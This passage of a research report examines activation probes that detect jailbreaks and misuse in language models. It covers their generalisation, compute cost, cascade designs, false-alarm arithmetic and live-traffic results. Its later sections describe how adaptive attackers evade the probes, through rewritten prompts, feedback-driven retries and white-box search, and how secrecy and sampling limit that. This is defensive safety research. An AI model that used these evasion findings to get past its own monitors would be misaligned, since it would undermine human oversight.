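The separation between goal and framing was only partial. On Llama-3-8B, differences in goal explained 37% of the variation in the goal vectors, while differences in framing explained 18%. The framing vectors were more mixed, with framing explaining 22% of their variation and goal 18%.

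Their detector, FrameShield, uses the framing vectors. It learns what framing is normal from about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags prompts whose framing is unusual. The threshold is meant to flag about 5% of harmless prompts. One version reads the model's last layer, and the other reads whichever layer best separated 125 harmful prompts from 125 harmless ones. The second version was more accurate than JBShield, an earlier activation-based detector, on all eight models tested.

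To test new topics, Farzam and colleagues left some categories of goal, such as fraud, out of the harmless reference prompts. Averaged over the eight models, accuracy was:

| Version of FrameShield | Known categories | New categories |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 73% | 72% |
| Selected layer | 81% | 74% |

The last-layer version was, on average, almost as accurate on new categories as on known ones. Choosing a layer raised average accuracy by eight points on known categories but by less than two on new ones. Results also varied widely between models. With a selected layer, accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 94% on known categories to 65% on new ones, while accuracy on Llama-3-8B rose from 76% to 83%.

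This result is encouraging for new topics, though the test may be easier than it appears. The reference prompts did not include the new categories, but the network that separates goal from framing may have been trained on them.

A detector that uses only the framing also can't tell a novelist from an attacker posing as one. If goal and framing were perfectly separated, a harmless question and a harmful one in the same film-script framing would have identical framing vectors and get the same score. Farzam and colleagues deliberately keep some overlap between the goal and framing vectors, partly because a safety check may need information about how the two interact.

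A developer could test a probe on new pairings by leaving particular combinations of goal and framing out of the training prompts. This would be an easy test, because a harmful goal stays harmful in any framing, so the probe could pass by detecting the goal alone.

### What the model can read

The best result on a new strategy comes from He and colleagues, who tested their probe on text disguised with five character-level encodings. They trained the probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for plain text. The original model couldn't read the encodings, and the probe's AUROC on encoded text was about 0.60. After they fine-tuned the model to read them, the same probe reached an AUROC of up to 0.9885 without retraining. Its AUROC on plain text was 0.999.

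The probe's weights did not change, so the improvement must come from the model's activations. Once the model could decode the text, harmful requests produced activations similar enough to those for plain text that the probe still worked, so its performance depends on what the model can decode.

This limit usually does little harm with encoded requests, because if the model can't read a request, it can't give the attacker much help with it.

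The test doesn't show that the probe detects harm rather than just the subject matter. Decoding a message about biological weapons reveals both its topic and its purpose, so a probe that responded only to the topic would recover in the same way.

A probe can also fail even when the model understands that a request is harmful. The models that Wang and colleagues tested could identify harmful requests when asked, but probes on the same models missed most harmful requests from new datasets.

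### A test with new pairings

None of the tests above measures how a probe handles new pairings of parts it saw in training, where only the combination is harmful. Such a test needs parts that are harmful in some pairings and harmless in others, as in the example of keys and houses.

Suppose the first part of each pair describes the alarm system in a particular building, and the second asks about the weaknesses of a particular make of alarm. The pair helps a burglar if the makes match and is useless otherwise. With six makes, four buildings for each make and four questions about each make, there are 24 first parts and 24 second parts. They form 576 pairs, of which 96 match. The developer could divide them as follows:

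| Set | Matching pairs | Mismatched pairs | Appearances of each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 72 | 72 | Three in matching pairs, three in mismatched pairs |
| Held out | 24 | 24 | One in a matching pair, one in a mismatched pair |

Each part appears equally often in harmful and harmless pairs, so no single part predicts the label. Each pair should appear in several wordings, with different wordings for training and testing. The building descriptions should identify the alarm's make without naming it, since a probe could otherwise learn to detect a repeated name. Some extra harmless pairs should match a building with a harmless question about its alarm, such as how to change the battery. If the probe flags these as often as the harmful pairs, it is detecting that the question matches the building rather than detecting misuse.

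The held-out pairs fall into 12 groups of four. Each group has two buildings with different makes of alarm and one question about each make, which gives two matching pairs and two mismatched ones. A group's score is the share of its four comparisons between a matching and a mismatched pair in which the matching pair ranks higher. As with the keys and houses, a probe that only adds the parts' scores gets exactly 0.5 in every group. If the ranking within each group were random, the average over 12 groups would exceed 0.69 only about 2% of the time.

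A harder version would remove every matching pair for two of the makes from the training data, leaving their parts only in mismatched pairs, and test the probe on groups formed from those two makes. Rotating through the makes two at a time again gives 12 groups. Because the probe would be trained on no harmful examples for those makes, it could pass only by learning what a match is.

The combination of results would show what the probe had learned:

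| Training pairs in new wordings | Held-out pairs | Makes with no matching pairs in training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The probe detects matches in general |
| High | High | Near 0.5 | The probe learned each make separately |
| High | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | The probe memorised the training pairs |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | The probe found no usable sign of a match |

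High scores in the first two columns would be evidence that the probe generalises to new pairings, and a high score in the third would make that evidence much stronger. A high score on the training pairs but 0.5 on the held-out pairs would be evidence against generalisation. Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory predicts this result if the activations for two pairs are similar only when the pairs share parts.

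The developer should also ask the model which pairs match. If the model can't identify them, a low probe score reflects the model's limits more than the probe's. If the model answers correctly but the probe still scores low, the model may compare the parts only when asked. The developer can check this by running the probe on test prompts that ask for the comparison.

The developer can check the test itself by sending the two parts in separate sessions and adding the probe's scores. If each part has the same wording in all its pairs, the result must be exactly 0.5 in every group. Any other result would mean that information about the pairing had leaked into the data.

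## Running cost and false alarms in deployed systems

Nearly all exchanges on a commercial service are harmless, so a monitor uses most of its compute checking ordinary traffic. A probe needs little compute for this, but the service still has to deal with the false alarms.

### Operations per token

Cunningham and colleagues estimate a probe's cost for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. They give it 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A linear probe on all layers does one multiplication and one addition for each of these numbers, which comes to

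2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations per token.

The usual estimate for a language model is two operations per parameter per token. A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters therefore needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many as the probe. The guarded model needs about 54 billion, so the classifier adds about 15% to the computation and the probe adds 0.0007%. Even if the guarded model had twice as many layers and twice as many numbers in each activation, the classifier would still need 5,000 times as many operations as the probe.

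Nonlinear probes also take little compute. The probes in the Gemini study pass each activation through a network with two layers of 100 units. With 4,096 numbers per activation, this takes about 840,000 operations per token. That is only about twice as many as the linear probe needs, because the network reads one layer of the model while the linear probe reads 46. Kramár and colleagues estimate that running their probes costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model.

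Some detectors fall between a probe and a separate classifier. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham and colleagues compared several on prompts about biological weapons. They could not publish the true costs for commercial reasons, so they used illustrative ones:

| Detector | Extra computation, as a share of the main model's |
|---|---|
| Linear probe with a moving average | 0.1% |
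| Linear probe after an added question | 3% |
| Copy of the model's last layer, retrained as a classifier | 4.25% |
| Separate text classifiers, smallest to largest | 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% |

The probe in the second row reads the model's activation after an added question about whether the prompt contains harmful biological information. It needs extra computation because the main model has to process that question, yet it did no better than the moving-average probe. The retrained layer detected attacks about as well as the classifier that added 25% to computation, but it added only 4% because it shares all the earlier layers with the main model. A developer who can accept that increase therefore has a stronger option than a linear probe, at least on stored attacks.

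A probe is also faster than a separate classifier because it can score each token of an answer as the model generates it, while the classifier has to process the new text first.

### What the count leaves out

Only an organisation that runs the model can read its activations. A company that buys access to someone else's model can put a text classifier in front of it, but it can't add a probe unless the provider offers one.

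A probe also works with only one model, because its weights refer to particular entries in that model's activations. Anthropic trained one probe on Claude Sonnet 4 for its tests on stored attacks and needed another for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A text classifier takes text as input, so a developer can move it to a new model unchanged. To retrain a probe, the developer can reuse the labelled texts, and Cunningham and colleagues found that about a quarter of their dataset was enough. But the developer still has to set a new threshold and test again for every new model.

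Storing the activations for training can be harder than fitting the probe. At two bytes per number, one layer of the Gemma example takes about 8 kilobytes per token. For a prompt of a million tokens, that is 8 gigabytes for one layer and 377 gigabytes for all 46. Anthropic's team recomputed the activations during training because moving them in and out of memory was slower than computing them again. The Google DeepMind team used a single layer and saved its activations to disk.

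Loading the activations of very long prompts made training on them 22 times as expensive in the Gemini study. The team had to write its own data-loading software, which increased chip utilization about fivefold.

Deployment takes engineering work too. Kramár and colleagues thank 15 people by name for adding probes to Gemini. At Anthropic, bugs in the software around the classifier sometimes worked as jailbreaks, which a better classifier would not have stopped.

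### Cascades and their thresholds

In a cascade, the probe screens everything and a costlier classifier checks what the probe escalates. The simplest version has one threshold for escalation. If c₁ is the cost of the probe, c₂ the cost of the classifier and f the share of traffic escalated, the cost per exchange is

c₁ + f · c₂.

If the classifier is as large as the main model (c₂ = 100%) and the probe escalates 5% of traffic, the total is 5.1% of the main model's compute, including the illustrative 0.1% for the probe. The classifier accounts for nearly all of that, so reducing the probe's compute would save almost nothing, while halving the escalated share would nearly halve the total. In the 2025 study, cascades of this type cut compute more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance.

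The threshold for escalation can be low because a false alarm from the probe only triggers a second check. If the probe escalates 5% of harmless exchanges and the classifier flags 1% of those, the overall false alarm rate is 0.05%. But the hit rates multiply too. If the probe escalates 95% of attacks and the classifier catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 90%. A composed attack that the probe scores below the threshold gets through even if the classifier would have flagged it.

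Cunningham and colleagues found that a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its strongest classifier alone. They think the two detectors made different mistakes, so the first screened out more of the classifier's false alarms than of its correct detections. They warn that this advantage may not hold against attackers who learn to stay below the first detector's threshold.

The cascade in the Gemini study passes a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold, and sends it to a language model if the score is in between. To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a cascade that sends every prompt to the language model. They then raise the lower threshold or lower the upper one in steps, each time choosing the change that adds less error per language-model call avoided. The resulting middle band need not be symmetric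 around the probe's usual threshold, which is useful when one kind of mistake matters more than the other.

A cascade that sends the probe's least certain prompts to a language model can make fewer errors than either makes alone. Suppose, as an invented example, that on 1,000 prompts the probe makes 26 errors and the language model makes 20. If 20 of the probe's errors are among the 80 prompts it is least sure about, and the language model makes 8 errors on those 80, the cascade makes 6 + 8 = 14 errors. This works only if the probe's scores indicate where it is likely to be wrong, because sending 80 random prompts to the language model would barely help.

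Kramár and colleagues report a similar result for a cascade of their selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Passing about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower overall error than either detector alone. They also report that a cascade can outperform Flash at about one fiftieth of its cost. That cost is inconsistent with the 8% share if every Flash call costs the same, because 8% of the calls would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on every case. An appendix gives the share as about 3% for what is supposed to be the same cascade. The probe costs too little to explain these discrepancies, so the saving is probably between twelvefold and fiftyfold.

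The gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, and Kramár and colleagues warn against relying on the apparent ranking of the methods. They also plotted the results for different thresholds on the test data, which may make the best cascade look slightly better than it is. Using the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second detector gave worse results than Flash at every level of cost, even though they didn't count the cost of the text Pro generates while reasoning.

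These results come from test sets with many attacks and hard negatives. On live traffic, a different share of prompts would fall between the thresholds, so the running cost would also differ.

### Anthropic's trial on live traffic

Anthropic ran its cascade on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The linear probe monitored every exchange and escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. For escalated exchanges, the system took a weighted average of the two logits, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. A probe logit of 2 and a classifier logit of −4 give −0.7, so a low classifier score can outweigh a moderately high probe score. The probe's score still affects the decision, whereas a simple cascade uses only the classifier's score for escalated exchanges.

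The system flagged 0.05% of queries, which means that roughly one escalated exchange in 110 ended in a flag. Cunningham and colleagues compare the system with three earlier ones, setting the cost of the oldest at 100:

| System | Relative cost | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
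| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system is by far the cheapest to run, but both intermediate systems refused fewer queries. The final system would have refused about 14 more queries in every 100,000 than the cascade of two text classifiers, which may be acceptable given that it cuts the cost by a factor of eight. The difference may come partly from the traffic, since the company measured the systems at different times and tested the final system in a trial where it didn't actually refuse any queries.

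A rough calculation shows how much of the saving is due to the probe. In the cascade of two text classifiers, the smaller one screened all traffic and used 21.4 of the 27.8 units of compute, or about 77%. The larger one used the other 6.4 units to check about 10% of traffic. At that rate, checking 5.5% of traffic would take 3.5 units, which is the reported total for the whole final system. The probe therefore uses almost no compute to replace a classifier that used 21.4 units.

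The final system costs about a fortieth as much to run as the single exchange classifier, but the probe accounts for only a factor of eight. The rest came earlier, from newer models, more efficient software and the cascade of text classifiers.

The saving on live traffic was also smaller than tests on stored exchanges had suggested. In those tests, a cascade with a probe did better than the Haiku classifier alone at a hundredth of its cost. On live traffic, with 5.5% escalated, the cascade costs about an eighteenth as much as the classifier alone. A more cautious escalation threshold would explain the difference.

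Anthropic puts the added computation at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, compared with 23.7% for its first published system. The same classifier adds a larger percentage when it guards a model that uses less computation.

Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries" and calls it an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%. In the paper, 0.05% is the share of all queries flagged, so the false alarm rate is a little lower if some of the flagged queries were real attacks. The 87% drop is harder to accept as a measure of progress, because Anthropic's later version of the old design refused only 0.073%. Refusals fell by about a third from that version.

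In normal use, unlike in this shadow deployment, honest users would rephrase refused questions and attackers would try other approaches, which would change the traffic the system has to classify.

### Use of probes in 2026

Google and OpenAI also use probes on their models but have released less detail about how the probes perform on live traffic. Kramár and colleagues give error rates for the Gemini probes only on test sets.

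In July 2026, OpenAI added "activation classifiers" to two of its three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The classifiers cover sensitive subjects and can intervene while the model is writing. In a September post about preparing its next model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists detecting cyber abuse among the classifiers' purposes. OpenAI says an August update to GPT-5.6 kept the same safeguards.

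The design appears to be another cascade. NeuralTrust, an AI security company, describes a system that pauses the answer when the activations look suspicious, while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue. The trade publication SecurityWeek also reports that a flag from one of the real-time classifiers pauses the answer. A false alarm at that stage only briefly delays an honest user's answer.

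OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much "potentially harmful activity" as those of earlier models. This figure covers all the safeguards together, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of the activation classifiers. It also doesn't show that the system catches ten times as many attacks, because a lower threshold would also increase the number of blocks. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can get in the way of honest users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. This makes false alarms less disruptive, which matters if a service deliberately sets its thresholds low.

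OpenAI also has automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. These systems matter more than the activation classifiers for decomposition attacks, because each activation reflects only one session.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a false alarm rate of 0.05% can produce far more false flags than true ones. Suppose a service handles ten million exchanges, 100 of which are attacks, and its detector catches 90% of attacks. It raises 90 true flags and about 5,000 false ones, so only 1.8% of its 5,090 flags are correct. If π is the share of exchanges that are attacks, h the hit rate and a the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

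πh / (πh + (1 − π)a).

Changing one number at a time shows what matters most:

| Change to the example | True flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| The detector catches every attack | 100 | 5,000 | 2.0% |
| The false alarm rate falls to 0.005% | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| There are 10,000 attacks | 9,000 | 4,995 | 64% |

When attacks are this rare, catching every one barely raises the share of flags that are real attacks. Lowering the false alarm rate raises it much more.

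A flag that is right one time in 57 can justify withholding an answer or running another check, but not banning a user. Repeated flags are stronger evidence. Suppose the ten million exchanges come from 100,000 accounts with 100 exchanges each, and ten of them made ten attacks each. If false alarms were independent, only about two honest accounts would get three or more flags, while practically all ten attackers would. Real false alarms tend to recur for the same users, so the number of honest accounts with three or more flags would be higher. An attacker can also avoid repeated flags by spreading the requests over many accounts.

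An average rate also doesn't show who gets the false alarms. If 20,000 of the exchanges are honest questions about the science behind a weapon, and half of the 5,000 false alarms fall on them, the detector flags one in eight of those questions, compared with about one in 4,000 of the other exchanges. This matters especially for probes because Anthropic's probes flagged more harmless scientific requests than its text classifiers did. A service that publishes only its overall refusal rate could appear to have almost no false alarms even if some researchers can barely use it.

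### The attacks that nobody counts

Deployment figures can show how often a system escalates or flags an exchange and how much computation it uses, but not how many attacks it missed, because a missed attack looks the same in the records as a harmless exchange.

The number of flags also gives almost no indication of whether attacks are occurring. In the example, a service with no attacks would raise about 5,000 flags, and that number would typically vary by about 70 by chance. The 90 true flags would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance variation, even if the operator knew the false alarm rate exactly. If the detector missed all 100 attacks, the number of flags would be the same as with no attacks.

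Checking a random sample of unflagged exchanges doesn't solve the problem. In the example, ten missed attacks are spread among almost ten million unflagged exchanges, so a team that reviewed 100,000 of them would have about a 90% chance of finding no attack. If it found none, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 300 attacks had been missed, which is three times the number of all attacks in the example, including those caught.

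The team would do better to review exchanges that scored just below the threshold, or to run a newer detector on old traffic. But both methods find only attacks that some detector responds to. Even a perfect reviewer could read an exchange from a decomposition attack and see nothing wrong with it. Anthropic's figure of 0.05% is therefore compatible with either few or many such attacks.

To estimate a miss rate, a developer has to test the system with known attacks. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely those attacks resemble real ones, including attacks by people who have learned how the probe behaves.

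## Attackers who adapt to the probe

An attacker's chances of getting past a probe depend on how much the attacker can observe. Someone who uses a commercial model through its website can see whether a prompt was blocked, but often can't tell whether the probe, another classifier or the model itself blocked it. After many attempts, the pattern of blocks can show the attacker what to change. More detailed feedback, such as the probe's score, makes this easier. An attacker who has a copy of the model can also compute how each change to a prompt affects the activations.

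Stored attacks can't measure any of this, because the people who wrote them weren't responding to the detector under test.

### Prompts rewritten by a model

Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro work short cyberattack requests into narratives that made them less obvious. Rewriting can remove the harm along with the obvious wording, so an automatic grader compared the model's answers with those that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original requests.

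In the final version of what Kramár and colleagues call "adaptive red teaming", the rewriting model got only one try per request and no feedback. The team had adapted the attack earlier, by using AlphaEvolve to improve the model's instructions, which raised the success rate of a single try from 20% to 26%.

A second test used about 17,000 prompts, made by applying published jailbreaks to the same kind of short request. The training data contained neither these jailbreaks nor any rewritten prompts. The table shows the share of attacks that each detector missed.

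| Detector | Plain short attacks | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 70.48% | 47.56% |
| Linear, moving average with maximum | 11.37% | 2.95% | 14.15% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 2.40% | 43.39% |
| Selected rolling probe | 8.58% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Rolling probe with MultiMax aggregation | 8.12% | 3.58% | 22.97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58% | 8.74% | 20.65% |
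| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.01% | 10.64% | 33.87% |

The selected probe did better on known jailbreaks than on the plain requests behind them. The jailbreak text itself may raise the probe's score. If so, the probe would also flag harmless requests placed in the same text, but the test didn't include any.

The selected probe, a better design than the mean probe, had a miss rate 68 percentage points lower on known jailbreaks but only five points lower on rewritten prompts. This fits the team's conclusion that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". They cite other work arguing that a large reduction may be impossible.

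The MultiMax variant looks like an exception. Of the 431 rewritten prompts, the selected probe missed 183, the variant missed 99 and Flash missed 89. The gap between the variant and Flash could easily be due to chance, while the selected probe was clearly worse than both. But the variant also flagged 12.75% of the short hard negatives, compared with 6.71% for the selected probe, so part of its advantage may come from a looser threshold. The moving-average probe missed even fewer rewritten prompts, but it also flagged three quarters of the harmless security conversations.

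Stricter thresholds, set by weighting misses at 1 instead of 5, reduced the share of short ordinary prompts that the selected probe flagged from 0.7% to 0.21%. At these thresholds, the selected probe missed 69.61% of the rewritten prompts and the variant missed 53.13%. A service that can tolerate very few false alarms would therefore let through most of these attacks if it relied on either probe alone.

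### Repeated tries and feedback

Kramár and colleagues also tested whether feedback helps an automated attacker. They ran the attacker 20 times on each of 100 harmful requests, with up to ten turns per run. After each turn, the attacker received feedback on whether its prompt had passed the monitor and whether the answer was harmful.

They compared this with an attacker that makes the same number of separate first tries and learns nothing in between. If a share s of first tries succeeds on a given request, the chance that at least one of T separate tries succeeds is

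1 − (1 − s)ᵀ.

The separate tries did better at every number of turns above one. In a later version, the attacker also received examples of successful and failed attacks from other runs. It then did better than separate tries, but by a negligible margin.

The experiment doesn't show that the probe is safe against feedback, because it tested how well only one language model used the feedback, and a person or a stronger model might use it better. It also shows how often an attacker could succeed just by retrying. If s were 0.2 for every request, at least one of ten independent tries would succeed 89% of the time. The real figure depends on how the successes are spread across requests. If half the requests had s = 0.4 and the other half could never succeed, the average success rate for one try would still be 20%, but ten tries would succeed on only about half the requests.

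An attacker who can see the probe's scores can use them to pick attacks that are more likely to evade it. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* tests this on its probe for prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. On Llama, the probe caught all attacks of two simpler evasive types. It caught only 65% when the attacker could use probe scores to choose among 21 versions of an attack, and 30% of these adaptive attacks succeeded. On Mistral, the probe caught none of the adaptive attacks.

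In another of these tests, the Llama probe stopped every attack, but it also stopped every harmless answer with a similar opening. It was therefore reacting to the opening rather than the harm, which testing on attacks alone would not have shown.

### Human red-teaming of a system with a probe

Anthropic offered rewards of up to $35,000 to people who could defeat the cascade that begins with a linear probe. Participants could attack the guarded model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as often as they liked. They were looking for a "universal" jailbreak, a single strategy that works on all eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

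The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues report one high-risk vulnerability, meaning a strategy that got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Finding it took 30 hours. No strategy got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail.

Of the four systems Anthropic tested, the one with a probe had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, but the rates are based on very few discoveries. If discoveries are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which gives a range of plausible rates for each system. For the system with one discovery, the upper limit is an expected count of 5.57, because a system that averaged 5.57 discoveries would have one or none only 2.5% of the time. Dividing 5.57 by the 198,000 attempts gives an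 upper limit of 28 discoveries per million attempts.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

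All four intervals overlap. If the oldest and newest systems were equally easy to break, the 14 discoveries would still split at least this favourably for the newest about 15% of the time.

The cascade of two text classifiers is the better comparison for the probe, because it and the cascade with a probe both went through the revised red-teaming programme. At the older cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 discoveries on average, and the cascade with a probe had one. If the two were equally robust, a result at least this good would occur about half the time. The data are also compatible with the newer system being five times as easy to break. Cunningham and colleagues describe its results as the strongest of the four, which is true of the observed rates. The test supports the weaker claim that replacing the first text classifier with a probe caused no visible loss of robustness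 and cut computation by a factor of eight.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the attempts aren't independent. One person may send hundreds of variations on a failing idea and then find several that work. The participants made 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours, an average of one every 32 seconds, so many attempts must have been small variations or scripted.

The conditions also changed between tests. Before testing the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones for practice, along with the grading criteria. It also raised the top reward from $25,000 to $35,000 and shifted reward money towards universal strategies. The practice material and larger rewards should make discoveries more likely, though the new questions could make them less likely. The guarded model was Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the oldest system, Claude Opus 4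 for the next two and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last.

The absence of a universal jailbreak for the system with a probe is limited evidence that it is secure. Participants in the programme found four universal jailbreaks for the oldest system and one for the single exchange classifier, but none for the cascade of two text classifiers in 569,000 attempts. Expert red-teamers outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for that cascade, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The system with a probe was tested with about a third as many attempts as the cascade, so experts might well break it too.

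Participants found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours. This supports only the conclusion, with 95% confidence, that they would find fewer than one per 580 hours on average. Those 580 hours are about 14 weeks of full-time work for one person, which a determined group could manage.

Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI for red-teaming versions of their system, but don't report separate results for these tests.

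These figures all describe the whole system. Participants had to get past the model's own refusals as well as the probe and the text classifier, and Anthropic tested the probe by itself only on stored attacks. The programme also rewarded strategies that draw detailed harmful answers from the model, which covers reconstruction attacks but not the collection of harmless-looking answers in separate sessions.

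In one respect the participants had it easier than real attackers, because they could keep trying after being caught. Anthropic counted only attempts by users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. The 198,000 attempts therefore included at least 9,900 refusals. The same system flagged 0.05% of queries on live traffic, so every counted participant had a refusal rate at least a hundred times the average. A service that tracked refusals by account would have noticed these participants quickly. The 5% cutoff could also have excluded a very skilled attacker who rarely triggered the classifiers.

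An attacker can spread failed attempts over many accounts, but a stateful monitor may still recognise the attack. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which six red-teamers with full access to such a monitor made more than 100,000 attacks in two months. They tended to reuse variants of an attack across sessions and user names, so the monitor had several related requests to compare.

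### Attackers with access to the model's internals

Research has shown that attackers who can compute on a model's internals can evade activation probes. Most of the good results for probes come from tests without such attackers. He et al. acknowledge that they tested their probe on largely fixed attacks and did not fully account for attackers who optimise against it.

Reading several layers at once may make evasion harder. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) tested this with Sentinel, a small nonlinear probe that reads the prompt's last token at five to eight layers, depending on the model. The attacker knew which layers Sentinel used, all its weights and its threshold.

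The attack succeeded every time against a version of Sentinel that read only one layer, taking an average of 13 steps of automatic search. It succeeded in at most 58% of cases against the full version, with up to 500 steps. Liu and colleagues found that changes that lowered the score in early layers often raised it in deeper ones, so the search stalled.

That is a real improvement, but it doesn't support their stronger claims that Sentinel keeps more than 94% accuracy under attacks of this kind and that its design makes such attacks effectively infeasible. If 58% of attacks evade the detector, it catches only 42%. The 94% figure is closer to their results on fixed collections of prompts.

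They also report that an "enhanced" attack always failed. This attack had to evade the detector while keeping the activations close to those for a request that the model refuses. The extra condition makes the attacker's task harder, and a real attacker could drop it. A failed search also doesn't prove that no evasive prompt exists.

However, the 58% may overstate what an attacker would gain. The search, as described, only lowered the detector's score, with no check that the model still gave a useful harmful answer. Many changes that hide a request from the probe could also make the request harder for the model to understand.

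The test was also narrow, with 1,000 sexual prompts as the harmful training examples and 1,000 descriptions of scenes at home as the harmless ones. A probe trained on these examples may rely on cues that are unusually easy to remove. Anthropic's probe reads every layer and was trained on far more relevant data, so it might be harder to evade, but we can't tell from Liu and colleagues' results how much harder.

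### What secrecy, variety and a second classifier add

Keeping the probe's weights secret forces an attacker to work from outcomes or from a different probe. How much this helps depends on how similar the two probes are. Suppose a change to the prompt moves an activation by a distance s in exactly the direction that lowers one linear probe's logit fastest. The logit of a second probe with weights w then falls by

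s · |w| · c,

where |w| is the length of w and c is the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights. If both have length 1 and c is 0.6, a change that lowers the first logit by 5 lowers the second by 3. An attack with a logit of 2 on the hidden probe would end up at −1. With a cosine of 0.2, it would end up at 1, and a probe with a threshold of 0 would still flag it.

Secrecy therefore helps most when the hidden probe differs from any that an attacker could build. Real attackers have less control than this calculation assumes, because they can't move a prompt's activation in every direction by rewording it. Secrecy is easier to maintain for a closed commercial model. If the weights are public, attackers can study the activations directly, and only the probe remains hidden.

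A service could also run several probes and flag a text if any of them fires. If an attack has a 40% chance of evading each of three probes, it evades all three 6.4% of the time when their misses are independent, but 40% of the time when they all miss the same attacks. Probes trained on the same data will probably be closer to the second case. Extra probes also add false alarms, so three probes that each flag 0.1% of harmless traffic could together flag up to 0.3%.

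Choosing one of the probes at random for each request would avoid the extra false alarms, but it would help a persistent attacker. Kramár and colleagues warn against randomised decisions because an attacker can resend the same request until it gets through. If a blocked request had a 10% chance of passing each time, at least one of ten tries would succeed 65% of the time. Resending an identical prompt doesn't help against a fixed rule, because the result is the same each time.

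A text classifier makes different mistakes from a probe, so an attack that has to get past both is harder to construct. In Anthropic's cascade, however, the classifier checks only the 5.5% of traffic that the probe escalates, so an attack that avoids escalation only has to get past the probe. Avoiding escalation is still harder than avoiding a block by the probe alone, because the attack has to score below the most suspicious 5.5% of ordinary traffic.

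The service could make this route riskier for attackers by also sending a random 1% of the remaining traffic to the classifier. This would increase the classifier's work by about 17%. If an attacker had 100 exchanges below the probe's threshold, there would be a 63% chance that the classifier read at least one. Unlike choosing between probes at random, this sampling never causes the service to miss a request it would otherwise have flagged. But it would rarely catch an attacker who needs only a few answers.
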